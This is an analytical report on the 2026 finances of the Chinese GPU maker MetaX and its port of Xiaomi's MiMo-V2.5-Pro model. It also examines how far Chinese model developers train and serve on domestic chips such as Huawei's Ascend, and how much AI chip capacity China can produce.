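MetaX's profit for the first half of 2026 gives a misleading picture of its business. The company's investments rose in value by 887 million yuan, more than its profit before tax, and MetaX says such gains will not last. 每日经济新闻's *沐曦股份：预计2026年前三季度净利润5.87亿元至7.17亿元，同比扭亏为盈* (2026) reports that MetaX attributed its return to profit partly to investments in companies in its supply chain.

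The reverse happened in the third quarter. 第一财经's *沐曦股份：前三季度营收28.24亿元，同比增长128.45%* (2026) reports a net profit of 639 million yuan for the first nine months, only 27 million more than for the first six. But the ordinary business earned 308 million yuan in the third quarter. Other items must therefore have reduced profit by about 280 million yuan, most likely because some of the company's investments lost value again.

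MetaX's ordinary business was profitable in both the second and third quarters, which is better evidence of progress than the headline profit. Third-quarter revenue was higher than in the whole first half, which MetaX credits to a large rise in GPU shipments. The new C600 may account for much of that rise, but the published summary does not break down sales by chip.

MetaX had sold more than 25,000 GPUs by March 2025 and more than 55,000 by the end of that year, counting both the C series and its cheaper inference chips. These totals imply that it sold about 30,000 GPUs in the last nine months of 2025. Its revenue in that period was 1.32 billion yuan, or roughly 44,000 yuan per GPU. At that average price, its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would correspond to about 64,000 more GPUs. The actual number is probably lower if the C600 costs more than the C500.

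### Customers and clusters

By the end of 2025, MetaX's chips were in use in more than ten computing clusters. The half-year report mentions public AI platforms, telecom operators and commercial data centres in Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou, Changsha and Hong Kong. It names some partners, including the Shanghai branch of the telecom operator China Unicom, but does not give the number of chips they bought. Neither Xiaomi nor a company running Xiaomi's models is among the partners it describes.

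MetaX's half-year report lists MiMo-V2.5-Pro among the models that run on its software. This makes the April announcement somewhat more credible, because the company's directors are legally responsible for the report's accuracy. The report does not include the model's speed, the chips it runs on or any customers using it.

MetaX says in the report that a cluster of about a thousand of its GPUs trained a mixture-of-experts model with 128 billion parameters, ran for more than 14 days without a fault, and reached a model FLOPs utilisation of 60% to 80%. That is about three times the 23.4% that Pan and colleagues measured on C550s, but the figures may not be comparable because MetaX does not specify the chip, the number format or how it calculated the percentage.

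Even if the claim is correct, training a model like MiMo-V2.5-Pro would be a much larger job. The previous section estimates that it would take 10,000 C550s about four months, while inference needs 16 cards. Those 10,000 GPUs would be nearly a fifth of all that MetaX had sold by the end of 2025, and they would have to be connected in one cluster about ten times the size of the one MetaX describes.

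### Raising money and managing expectations

MetaX's listing in Shanghai in December 2025 raised 4.2 billion yuan, or 3.9 billion after costs. The company set aside 1.6 billion for its third-generation GPUs and 0.84 billion for the second generation, which includes the C600. Most of the rest is for a new inference chip and longer-term research.

*China's Nvidia challenger MetaX eyes Hong Kong share sale* (Chen, 2026) reported in June 2026 that MetaX planned to raise more money by selling shares in Hong Kong, to pay for new GPUs, supply chain investments and expansion abroad. In July, MetaX filed its application confidentially and was aiming to list by the end of the year, according to *Chinese GPU start-up MetaX confidentially files for Hong Kong listing* (Chan, 2026). The half-year report says the plan still needed approval from regulators in China and Hong Kong.

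In November 2026, the financial newspaper 每日经济新闻 covered MetaX's support for Tencent's Hy4 model in a brief market report, *沐曦股份曦云C系列GPU率先完成腾讯混元Hy4 Day 0适配* (2026). The report repeated the company's claim of "high throughput" and "low latency" without any figures.

On 9 July 2026, the same newspaper reported in a headline that an unnamed Chinese GPU maker worth 400 billion yuan had denied rumours that its orders were full into the next year. The company had also warned that it was still making losses and that its share price could fall sharply. MetaX has about 400 million shares, so it would be worth 400 billion yuan at 1,000 yuan per share. Its shares closed at about 830 yuan on their first day of trading. The description could also fit its competitor Moore Threads, so the denial is not good evidence about MetaX's orders.

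In MetaX's accounts, customers' advance payments fell from 116 million yuan at the end of 2025 to 35 million at the end of June 2026. They would more likely have risen if customers had been competing for chips many months ahead. However, state-owned buyers often pay late, and a large order backlog need not involve deposits.

### How MetaX compares with its competitors

MetaX is about the same size as Moore Threads and much smaller than Cambricon, two other Chinese AI chip designers listed in Shanghai. The Cambricon figures come from the Chinese technology site 天极网, and the Moore Threads figures come from IT之家's *摩尔线程 2026 年前三季度归母净利润 3769.73 万元，营收 32.89 亿元同比增长 319.15%* (2026).

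| Company | Revenue, January to September 2026 | Net profit | Net profit from ordinary business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | 9.53 billion yuan | 3.72 billion | 3.52 billion |
| Moore Threads | 3.29 billion yuan | 0.04 billion | −0.13 billion |
| MetaX | 2.82 billion yuan | 0.64 billion | 0.26 billion |

All three more than doubled their revenue compared with the same period of 2025. Much of MetaX's growth therefore comes from conditions that benefit all Chinese chip designers, such as the export controls and the demand for AI, and is weaker evidence of whether customers prefer its chips to those of its Chinese competitors.

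The consultancy Frost & Sullivan, which MetaX cites in its reports, estimates that Chinese customers spent 142.5 billion yuan on AI chips in 2024 and 303.9 billion in 2025. MetaX's revenue was equal to 0.52% of that spending in 2024 and 0.54% in 2025. Its revenue also includes servers, so its share of chip sales was probably a little lower. If MetaX grew faster than the market in 2026, its share will have risen, but judging by its revenue so far, it could be a few percent at most.

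Nvidia reported revenue of $17.1 billion from China, including Hong Kong, for the financial year that ended in January 2025. That is about 124 billion yuan, almost 170 times MetaX's revenue for 2024, although Nvidia's figure also includes products such as gaming cards. The gap has probably narrowed since then because of the restrictions on the H20 and China's own limits.

Huawei does not publish sales figures for its Ascend chips, so an exact comparison with MetaX is impossible. But Huawei had exclusive use of SMIC's most advanced production until about 2024, while MetaX had to rely on TSMC and then wait until May 2026 to produce a domestic replacement in volume.

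## How far Chinese model developers use domestic chips

Chinese developers now run many of their models on domestic chips, but few have trained a large one on them. In the easiest kind of adoption, a chipmaker ports a model that another company has already trained, as MetaX did with MiMo-V2.5-Pro. The developers that have gone furthest have mostly used Huawei's Ascend chips.

### Four degrees of adoption

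| Degree | Best-documented case | Who does most of the work | Closest case on MetaX's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chipmaker ports a finished model | Baidu's two-day port of MiMo-V2-Flash | The chipmaker | MiMo-V2.5-Pro |
| The developer helps with the port or designs the model around the chip | DeepSeek V4 on Ascend | Both | Xiaomi's general offer of code to chipmakers |
| The developer serves its customers on the chip | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Ascend | The developer | A GLM-5.1 service that uses C600s to process prompts |
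| The developer trains on the chip | China Telecom's Xing 4 on Ascend | The developer | SpikingBrain, and the 128-billion-parameter model in MetaX's half-year report |

The developer risks more with each degree. Xiaomi loses almost nothing if MetaX's port is slow, because Xiaomi's own service does not depend on it. A developer that serves customers on a chip pays for the hardware and loses business if the answers are slow or wrong. One that trains on the chip can lose months of work if the run fails. The third and fourth degrees are therefore much better evidence that a chip is good.

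Shen (2026) explains in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns general patterns from a huge amount of data. In post-training, engineers train it further to follow instructions or do a particular job, which takes much less computation than pretraining.

### Release-day ports

Several chipmakers often port the same model. Huawei, MetaX and Biren all adapted Step 3.5 Flash, a model from the Chinese company StepFun, according to Global Times. The newspaper also describes GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, as broadly compatible with domestic chips.

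MetaX has continued to make such announcements. It announced day-zero support for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on 17 June 2026 and for models from Tencent and Meituan on 7 July, according to headlines in 每日经济新闻. Support for MiniMax H3 followed on 3 August, as 第一财经 reported, and for Tencent's Hy4 on 20 November. MetaX claimed to be the first chipmaker to finish adapting Hy4, and said the model performed very well on long texts and complex tasks.

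MetaX has supported new models from at least five developers within seven months, which suggests that its engineers have a routine for this work. They may also have benefited from Huawei's work on vLLM. Hu Ting, an inference specialist at Huawei, said in December that Huawei had contributed vLLM's plugin mechanism, according to Global Times' *China's full-stack AI ecosystem matures*. MetaX's vLLM plugin probably relies on that mechanism.

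Release-day support is now so common that customers can learn little about a chip from it, though a chipmaker without it would stand out. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, said more than ten domestic chipmakers supported its SenseNova Loop-9B on release day, according to Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. The FlagOS project, run by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, can adapt a new model to 12 chips within a day. Industry insiders said in April that such support was now a condition for launching a model.

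### Designing a model with a chip in mind

DeepSeek released its V4 models on 24 April 2026, and Huawei announced support across its Ascend servers the same day. DeepSeek's engineers had done some of the work of supporting Ascend themselves. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a faster way to run a mixture-of-experts model, which they tested on both Nvidia and Ascend chips.

The method reduces the time chips spend waiting for each other. When experts are on different chips, each chip normally has to receive its tokens before it can start computing. DeepSeek's engineers divided the experts into small groups. While the chips compute one group, they fetch the tokens for the next and send back the results of the previous one. This made ordinary inference 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives without the method, and up to 1.96 times as fast when users needed very quick answers.

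The engineers also worked out how fast the links must be to hide all the communication. If each token is a list of h numbers and each expert has an internal width of d, one expert performs 6hd operations on the token. The chips transfer 3h bytes, with one byte per number on the way to the expert and two on the way back. For a chip that performs C operations per second and has a link that carries B bytes per second, the links are fast enough if

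C / B ≤ 6hd / 3h = 2d

In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, d is 3,072, so one GB per second of link bandwidth is enough for about 6.1 trillion operations per second. Faster links bring little further benefit, which helps makers of chips with slow links.

The same formula gives a rough idea of what MetaX could gain. MiMo-V2.5-Pro has narrower experts, with a d of 2,048, so a C500 running at 128 trillion operations per second would need about 31 GB per second of bandwidth, and MetaXLink provides several times that. If the model ran across two servers, half the traffic would use the network, which would need to carry about 16 GB per second per card but can carry only 12.5. The method could therefore hide most but not all of the delay. MetaX would need its own version, because DeepSeek initially published only the CUDA one.

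Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), writing for SemiAnalysis, also describe V4 as designed partly for inference on Ascend. Designing a model for Ascend would be stronger evidence of domestic chip use than testing a method on it.

China Telecom gives a clearer example in *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026). Huawei's Ascend 910C is strong at matrix multiplication but weaker at other arithmetic, and its memory bandwidth is limited. A model with fewer, wider layers spends more of its time on matrix multiplication. China Telecom's engineers compared two designs with 256 experts per layer:

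| | Deeper design | Wider design |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 60 | 45 |
| Internal width of each expert | 1,536 | 2,048 |
| Experts used per token | 6 | 8 |
| Prompt-processing throughput | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Writing throughput | 1.00 | 1.11 |

They chose the wider design, which also trained about 10% faster.

There is no sign that Xiaomi made such choices for MetaX. The model's size and FP8 weights suit a server with eight H200s much better than the 64 GB cards MetaX was mass-producing at the time. MetaX's engineers probably did most of the adapting, perhaps starting from code Xiaomi supplied to several chipmakers.

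### Serving customers on Ascend

DeepSeek has published the best evidence of a developer using domestic chips for its own customers. On 1 December 2026, it released the software it uses to serve DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950DT, along with two hours of data from the live service. Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* reports that DeepSeek compared the chip with an unnamed competitor:

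| | Ascend 950DT | Unnamed competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait for the first token | 277 milliseconds | 205 milliseconds |
| Writing speed per answer | 138 tokens per second | Not reported |
| Revenue per card per hour, at off-peak prices | About 118 yuan | About 320 yuan |

The last figure follows from the report that an Ascend card earned about 37% as much as the competitor's.

Prompts averaged about 98,000 tokens, but most of the input was already in the cache, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The 277-millisecond wait therefore does not mean that the chips can read that much text in that time.

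DeepSeek has not disclosed what either chip costs, so the revenue gap does not show which is more profitable. An Ascend card is the cheaper way to serve the model if it costs less than 37% as much per hour to own and run as the other chip. Even at a higher cost, it can be worth using if the developer cannot get enough of the other chip.

聯合新聞網's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* (2026) names Nvidia's B200 as the 950DT's competitor. It also cites a comparison with public test data in which the 950DT was slightly ahead of the H200. That would make the 950DT a real alternative to the H200, which Chinese companies can buy only with a US licence.

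However, DeepSeek has not replaced Nvidia's chips. The released software also supports the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. DeepSeek describes the traffic on Ascend as large, but the published figures do not show its share of the total.

DeepSeek did far more work to reach this stage than a release-day port requires. It published low-level programming tools for Ascend in September and the production code in December, more than seven months after V4 came out. Other companies can now reuse that code on Ascend, but Xiaomi has released nothing comparable for MetaX chips.

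### Post-training DeepSeek V4 on Ascend

Because DeepSeek published V4's weights, other organisations can train the model further. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute did so on Ascend 910Cs. The team updated all 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which takes much more memory than the common shortcut of training a small add-on. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) describes what is probably the same project and cites the Shenzhen government for a cluster size of about 1,000 chips.

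The existing open-source setup ran slowly on Ascend, with a model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) of 11.67%. The team found that communication took 52% of the time. Most of that time went to combining partial results across chips and passing data between groups of layers, and only about a seventh went to sending tokens to experts. The team credits the fast links in Huawei's large servers for keeping the expert traffic small.

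V4's sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones, was another problem because the chips were poorly suited to picking out scattered data. The attention kernels took about a quarter of the computing time while the arithmetic circuits were mostly idle. The team changed how it divided the model, rewrote slow kernels and used an AI agent to tune some of them. MFU rose to 34.22%, nearly three times the starting figure.

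The team then trained V4-Pro to solve planning problems, such as scheduling and transport. The run was fast and made the model better at these problems, raising its average score on four benchmarks from 70.16% to 77.33%.

This is good evidence that domestic chips can handle the memory and communication that training a very large model requires, but weaker evidence about pretraining, which needs many more chips to work together for much longer. Xiaomi's licence would allow someone to do the same with MiMo-V2.5-Pro on MetaX's chips, but they would first have to solve the memory and communication problems again with MetaX's software.

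### Pretraining on domestic chips

In mid-June 2026, Shen wrote that none of China's top models were known to have been pretrained on domestic chips. That changed within two weeks, when the food delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0. The table compares the main pretraining runs with Xiaomi's.

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleChat3-MoE, December 2025 | China Telecom | 105 billion to over 1 trillion | Varies | Thousands of Ascend chips |
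| LongCat-2.0, June 2026 | Meituan | 1.6 trillion | 48 billion | 50,000 domestic chips, maker unnamed |
| Xing 4, late 2026 | China Telecom | 285 billion | 17 billion | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro, April 2026 | Xiaomi | 1.02 trillion | 42 billion | Unknown |

Meituan called LongCat-2.0 the first trillion-parameter model to complete training and inference on a domestic cluster of 50,000 chips, according to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. The cluster's size matters to that claim because China Telecom's earlier *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes training models with over a trillion parameters entirely on Ascend chips, though those models attracted less attention.

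Meituan did not name the chipmaker but disclosed using Huawei's communication library, according to NDTV Profit's *China's Meituan Trains 'Country's Largest' 1.6-Trillion-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia Chips*. The chips were therefore very probably Huawei Ascends.

Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on more than 35 trillion tokens, according to *LongCat-2.0*, its description of the model. At six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly one and a half times as many as MiMo-V2.5-Pro needed. So a company with enough domestic chips could have trained a model like Xiaomi's on them by mid-2026.

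The individual chips did not have to be especially fast. Meituan says pretraining took "millions" of accelerator-days. If that means at least two million, each chip averaged no more than about 58 trillion useful operations per second. MetaX's C550 reached about 65 trillion with SpikingBrain, a much smaller model that needed far less communication between chips. MetaX has not shown that it can connect enough chips, however. In its half-year report, it describes a training cluster of about a thousand GPUs. A cluster of 50,000 would need nearly as many GPUs as MetaX had sold in total by the end of 2025.

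Memory would be a problem too. Meituan called it the main bottleneck because its chips had much less than the 80 GB on Nvidia's H800. MetaX's C500 and C550 have 64 GB.

In Meituan's own comparison, the resulting model, LongCat-2.0, scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test. That was slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at 58.6, but well below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, at 69.2.

ByteDance has also pretrained its open-weight Seed-OSS models on domestic chips, according to Global Times, which describes this as preparation for larger runs.

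### Why other developers still depend on Nvidia

Some leading developers still need foreign chips. In November 2026, The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. The new US rental rule threatens that access.

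Meituan succeeded with domestic chips, but it began working with them in 2023, about three years before it released LongCat-2.0. A company that has built its training software around Nvidia cannot switch in a few months, even if it can buy domestic chips.

It may not be able to buy them soon either. 聯合新聞網 reports that some companies that ordered the Ascend 950DT in the past two months will have to wait until the second half of 2027. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, similarly named limited computing power as the main reason he gave the company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100.

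Huawei's waiting list could bring MetaX customers, particularly for inference, but MetaX is still a small supplier. Suppliers shipped about two million AI accelerators for data centres in China in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times. At MetaX's average price in 2025, its revenue for those six months would correspond to about 30,000 GPUs, or 1.5% of the total.

### What Xiaomi trains and serves on

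The number format is the best clue to which chips Xiaomi used to train MiMo-V2.5-Pro. Xiaomi pretrained the model in FP8 mixed precision, according to 鉅亨網, which means it used FP8 for much of the arithmetic and more precise formats where errors would do more damage. The C600 is MetaX's only C-series chip known to support FP8, and MetaX began volume production of it after Xiaomi had released the model, so Xiaomi almost certainly did not train the model on MetaX's chips.

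Nvidia's H100 and related chips are the most likely candidates for the hardware used to train MiMo-V2.5-Pro, because they support FP8 and most Chinese developers are believed to have trained on Nvidia chips. Xiaomi could have owned the chips or rented them abroad.

It is also unclear which chips Xiaomi used to serve the model. For two weeks in June 2026, Xiaomi offered a version that ran about ten times as fast, at three times the usual price. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) reports more than 1,000 tokens per second from "a single standard 8-GPU commodity node", a description that could fit several makers' chips.

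Xiaomi's engineers reached this speed partly by storing the experts in FP4, a format that takes half a byte per value. They also used a small model to propose a block of tokens at once. FP4 reduces the weights to about 560 GB, which is too much for eight of MetaX's 64 GB C500s or C550s, so the server did not use those cards unless it kept some weights elsewhere. Eight H100s, H200s or C600s would have enough memory.

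Nvidia is again the most likely maker. Meituan and DeepSeek both publicised their use of domestic chips, and Xiaomi would have had good reason to do the same if a Chinese chip had set this record.

There is also no sign that domestic chips made Xiaomi's service cheaper. Xiaomi's engineers attribute their savings to the model's design and to better software. For example, the window layers store so little data that the software can move old cache data back from ordinary server memory while the GPUs are computing, so reusing a long conversation adds almost no delay. An operator could use the same methods on Nvidia's chips or, with enough work, on MetaX's.

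### After Xiaomi withdrew the model

TechNode reported that Xiaomi began redirecting requests for MiMo-V2.5-Pro to its successor, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, on 14 October 2026. A week later, according to the same report, Xiaomi withdrew the older model from its API, the service through which other companies' software uses a model. The new model costs the same and can also process images and other media.

It is unclear whether MetaX supports V2.6, although it could reuse much of its earlier work.

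The withdrawal also makes MetaX's original port harder to check. Until October, an operator could send the same questions to the port and to Xiaomi's service and compare the answers. Now they would have to run the original weights on other hardware, such as eight H200s, or find another company that still offers the model.

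## What analysts said it means for China's AI industry

On the day Xiaomi released the model, Global Times quoted two Chinese analysts who made much stronger claims than MetaX had. Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology industry alliance, said such adaptations showed that Chinese companies could now train their best models entirely on domestic platforms, and that the combination of Chinese models and Chinese chips was ready for large-scale commercial use. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst, expected domestic chips to make Chinese models substantially better, with models and chips strengthening each other. Global Times is state-run, and its article quoted nobody who disagreed.

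MetaX's port is not evidence for the claim about training and only weakly supports the others. Most independent analysts think China will remain short of AI chips for years, but they disagree about how much that matters.

### Whether China can train its top models on domestic chips

Running a finished model on a chip can show that the chip is able to generate answers from the model's weights, but not that it could have trained the model. Xiang's premise was that Chinese chipmakers had got finished Chinese models running. AMD and Amazon also supported MiMo-V2.5-Pro on release day, so the same reasoning would prove that Chinese companies can train top models on AMD's and Amazon's chips.

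Training also takes far more memory than inference and requires thousands of chips to work in sync for weeks. One failed machine can delay all the others, whereas an inference service can send requests to another server. MetaX's announcement contained no evidence of how its chips handle these demands.

However, inference chips can do part of post-training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many candidate answers, other software scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, points out that most of the time is spent writing the answers, which is inference. A developer could do that part on MetaX's chips and update the weights on others. But pretraining has to come first, so this would not be training a model entirely on domestic chips.

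Xiang could have cited better evidence, such as China Telecom's earlier report that it had trained models with over a trillion parameters on Huawei's Ascend chips. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) identifies iFLYTEK's Spark 3.5, from January 2024, as the first Chinese language model reportedly trained only on domestic hardware. But these were exceptions, since developers used Western hardware to train more than 90% of the 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 in the paper's data.

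Two months after Xiang spoke, Meituan released LongCat-2.0, which it had trained on 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham found Meituan's account feasible and consistent. The company's description of the chips' memory suggested they were Huawei's older Ascend 910B or something similar, and 50,000 of those could have finished the training in about 33 days. Cunningham also noted that independent benchmarks put LongCat-2.0 well below the leading models.

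So Xiang's conclusion was closer to the truth by the summer, though not for the reason he gave. It is still doubtful that Chinese developers can train their best models "fully" on domestic chips. Developers also need to run many experiments, so the final training run may take only a fifth of the computing power that goes into a new model. Cunningham estimates that a model on the scale of Moonshot's Kimi K3 would need 50,000 to 100,000 of Huawei's newest chips for much of a year.

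At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, Chinese practitioners similarly said that training the most advanced models still relied largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips outside China, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). MetaX and other chipmakers displayed clusters labelled "ready" for leading Chinese models, but Triolo warned that this did not mean all Chinese developers were training advanced models on domestic hardware.

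### Whether the combination is ready for commercial use

Xiang's second claim would require accurate answers, acceptable speed and cost, and enough chips for customers to buy. The best evidence for it involves Huawei, whose Ascend chips DeepSeek already uses to serve customers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that Huawei had allocated the company about 16,000 of them. Cunningham estimates that those chips could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they mostly ran the smaller V4 model. DeepSeek's API and enterprise products need an estimated 3 to 10 trillion a day, not counting its free chat service.

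MetaX's closest equivalent is the GLM-5.1 service that runs partly on its C600 GPUs. The port of MiMo-V2.5-Pro adds little to that without speeds, prices or accuracy scores.

Xiang also said domestic chips would reduce the risk of losing access to computing power. The port does help with this, because a company that lost access to Nvidia's chips could move MiMo-V2.5-Pro to MetaX's without first paying for a port. But it would still need to find enough MetaX chips. Dong Longfei, an executive at MetaX's competitor Moore Threads, said in July that demand for computing power exceeded supply, according to 杨 (2026), in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*.

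### Whether domestic chips will improve Chinese models

Moving a model to another chip does not change what it has learned, so at best MetaX's port gives the same answers as the original. Chinese chips can improve models only indirectly, for example by giving developers more computing power for experiments.

Ma's idea that models and chips strengthen each other is more plausible. Epoch AI, an American research organisation, describes how this could work for Huawei. Developers push Huawei's chips to their limits and find faults in CANN, its counterpart to CUDA. Huawei fixes the faults and learns early what new models need. Its improved chips then help developers build better models, which expose further faults. Export controls push more developers to take part, and those that publish their models' weights may be more willing to share design details with Huawei.

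Nvidia built much of its software lead through the same process, but Epoch AI thinks Huawei is only beginning it. Even with Huawei's engineers on site, DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its planned R2 model on Ascend chips, and Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, is somewhat more optimistic about the software in *Stack battles* (2026). Developers can now run standard PyTorch code on Ascend, and popular open-weight models give them a reason to try it. Bruegel still considers it an open question whether Ascend's software will attract enough developers to sustain itself, as CUDA has.

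For MetaX, there is evidence of only half of this process. Its engineers adapted their software to Xiaomi's model, but neither company has said that MetaX requested changes to the model or that Xiaomi requested changes to a chip.

In the short term, domestic chips may slow model developers down. Graylin and colleagues report that engineers spend a lot of time adapting models to these chips when they could be improving the models. Some developers may accept this delay for reasons other than performance. Liang told investors that DeepSeek bought Huawei's chips mainly to support the domestic industry, according to leaked minutes discussed in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. If so, a company's use of a domestic chip doesn't always mean that the chip is the best one available.

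### Whether running on Chinese chips means independence

Unlike Xiang, the OhmyNews commentator did not conflate inference with training, but still presented the release as a sign that China's semiconductor independence was beginning in earnest.

Running a model on five Chinese-designed chips doesn't show that China can do without foreign suppliers, even for inference, because all five chips could still depend on foreign factories. A teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C, cited by Epoch AI, found processors from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. MetaX also bought some of its memory from foreign makers in 2025.

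An OhmyNews article considered MiMo-V2.5-Pro a step beyond DeepSeek V4 because it ran on five Chinese companies' chips. For V4, it named only Huawei and Moore Threads. But TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that Cambricon and Hygon also supported V4 on its release day. The number of chips these companies can deliver matters more than the number of compatible designs.

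### How many chips China can make

Most independent estimates concern Huawei, which makes far more AI chips than MetaX. The most pessimistic assessment is *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which McGuire wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, in December 2025. Its main scenario used the high end of public estimates for Huawei's production, and a second scenario doubled those figures. Epoch AI made its own estimate in 2026.

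| | McGuire, main scenario | McGuire, high scenario | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips in 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Huawei chips in 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 1.5 million |
| Nvidia chips in 2026 | 6.75 million | 6.75 million | 5.9 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, 2026 | Under 3% | About 4% | Under 4% |

If Epoch AI is right, Huawei made twice as many chips in 2025 as McGuire's main scenario assumed. McGuire's conclusion still holds, because Nvidia makes several times as many chips and each is much more powerful. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's at 23 million.

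Memory is the main limit on Huawei's production. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Half use slower memory, and the rest depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in. Only three companies make HBM at a globally competitive scale, according to RAND's paper *High Bandwidth Memory* (Freed, Pilz and colleagues, 2026). By contrast, SemiAnalysis estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that SMIC, China's leading foundry, had well over the capacity Huawei needed to make millions of processors.

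With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, and pairs each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much computing power, for a combined gap of nearly 200 times. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much HBM and 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte, for a gap of about 100 times. So China's memory shortage should ease, but Huawei's weaker processors will become a bigger problem.

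MetaX has to compete for the same memory. Epoch AI assumes that in 2026 Huawei will get 75% of the HBM made by CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and all of XMC's much smaller output. The remaining 25% of CXMT's HBM would then be enough for only about 47,000 cards with 144 GB each, the capacity TrendForce reports for MetaX's C600. MetaX would have to share that supply with every other Chinese chip designer, although it can also use memory it has already bought.

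At an event in Beijing in January 2026, Yao Shunyu, who leads Tencent's AI work, called chip-manufacturing capacity "the primary bottleneck", according to The Lowdown Blog's *Chinese AI Leaders Now Admit They Can't Surpass US Without Better Chips* (2026).

### Whether China needs to match Nvidia

The best reply to these comparisons is that China only needs enough chips for its own developers, not enough to match Nvidia's worldwide output, and training a model like MiMo-V2.5-Pro takes a small share of them. Cunningham assumes that Ascend clusters use 30% of their peak computing power and spend 40% to 75% of the time making progress. On those assumptions, Xiaomi's training run would take the equivalent of 12,000 to 22,000 H100s for 30 days, which is at most 2.5% of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's 2026 production. A chip shortage therefore doesn't prevent China from training such a model, but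 it does limit how many China can train, how large they can be and how many people can use them.

Some financial analysts expect the shortage itself to end. Bernstein's *中国AI芯片大报告*, from the investment research firm, forecasts that domestic suppliers' share of China's AI chip market will rise from 17% in 2023 to 55% in 2027. By then, Bernstein thinks, sales may depend more on demand than on supply. According to Aigazine's *China AI chip market*, Bernstein expects domestic production to overtake demand in 2028:

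| Year | Domestic production | Chinese demand |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $16 billion | $37 billion |
| 2027 | $39 billion | $69 billion |
| 2028 | $91 billion | $88 billion |

The surplus depends on production more than doubling in a year. That looks optimistic, because Epoch AI uses estimates in which CXMT's HBM capacity grows by only about 80% in 2028. Chipmakers could make up some of the difference with slower memory, foreign HBM or higher prices. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* instead describes a still-widening gap between supply and demand, with shortages of advanced processors, HBM and packaging.

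Goldman Sachs expects a slower recovery. It forecasts that China's supply of wafers for advanced chips, those made at 7 nanometres or below, will grow by 46% a year through 2035, according to Caixin's *China’s Advanced Chip Supply to Surge 46% Annually Through 2035, Goldman Says* (2026). Goldman also expects demand to grow by 17% a year and puts the current shortfall at 92%, according to Observatorio Global's *China’s advanced chip supply to surge by 2035 despite equipment bottlenecks*. At those rates, domestic supply would rise from 8% of demand to about 73% in ten years. The forecast covers processors, so this growth would not by itself solve the HBM shortage.

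A higher market share for domestic companies also doesn't mean that China is self-sufficient in chips. If the US and Chinese governments keep Nvidia's chips out, that share will rise even if domestic companies produce no more chips than before.

### Whether export controls speed up Chinese substitution

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that export controls have given Chinese companies their own reason to buy domestic chips, which decades of Chinese industrial policy could not do. The companies used to avoid domestic chips because foreign ones were better, but now they fear losing their foreign suppliers. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Chinese companies' share of China's market for chipmaking equipment rose from 10% to 15% before the controls to 25% in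 2024 and 35% in 2025. It also cites a TrendForce forecast that domestic designers will have half of China's AI chip market in 2026.

MetaX fits this account well, since it credits the controls with part of its own industry's boom.

Substitution can increase while China's total computing power falls further behind, which weakens the argument. CSIS acknowledges that the gains in equipment probably come mostly from tools for older kinds of chips, and that the controls have kept China from making chips much more advanced than 7 nanometres. Likewise, McGuire forecasts that Huawei's production will grow while its share of combined output shrinks.

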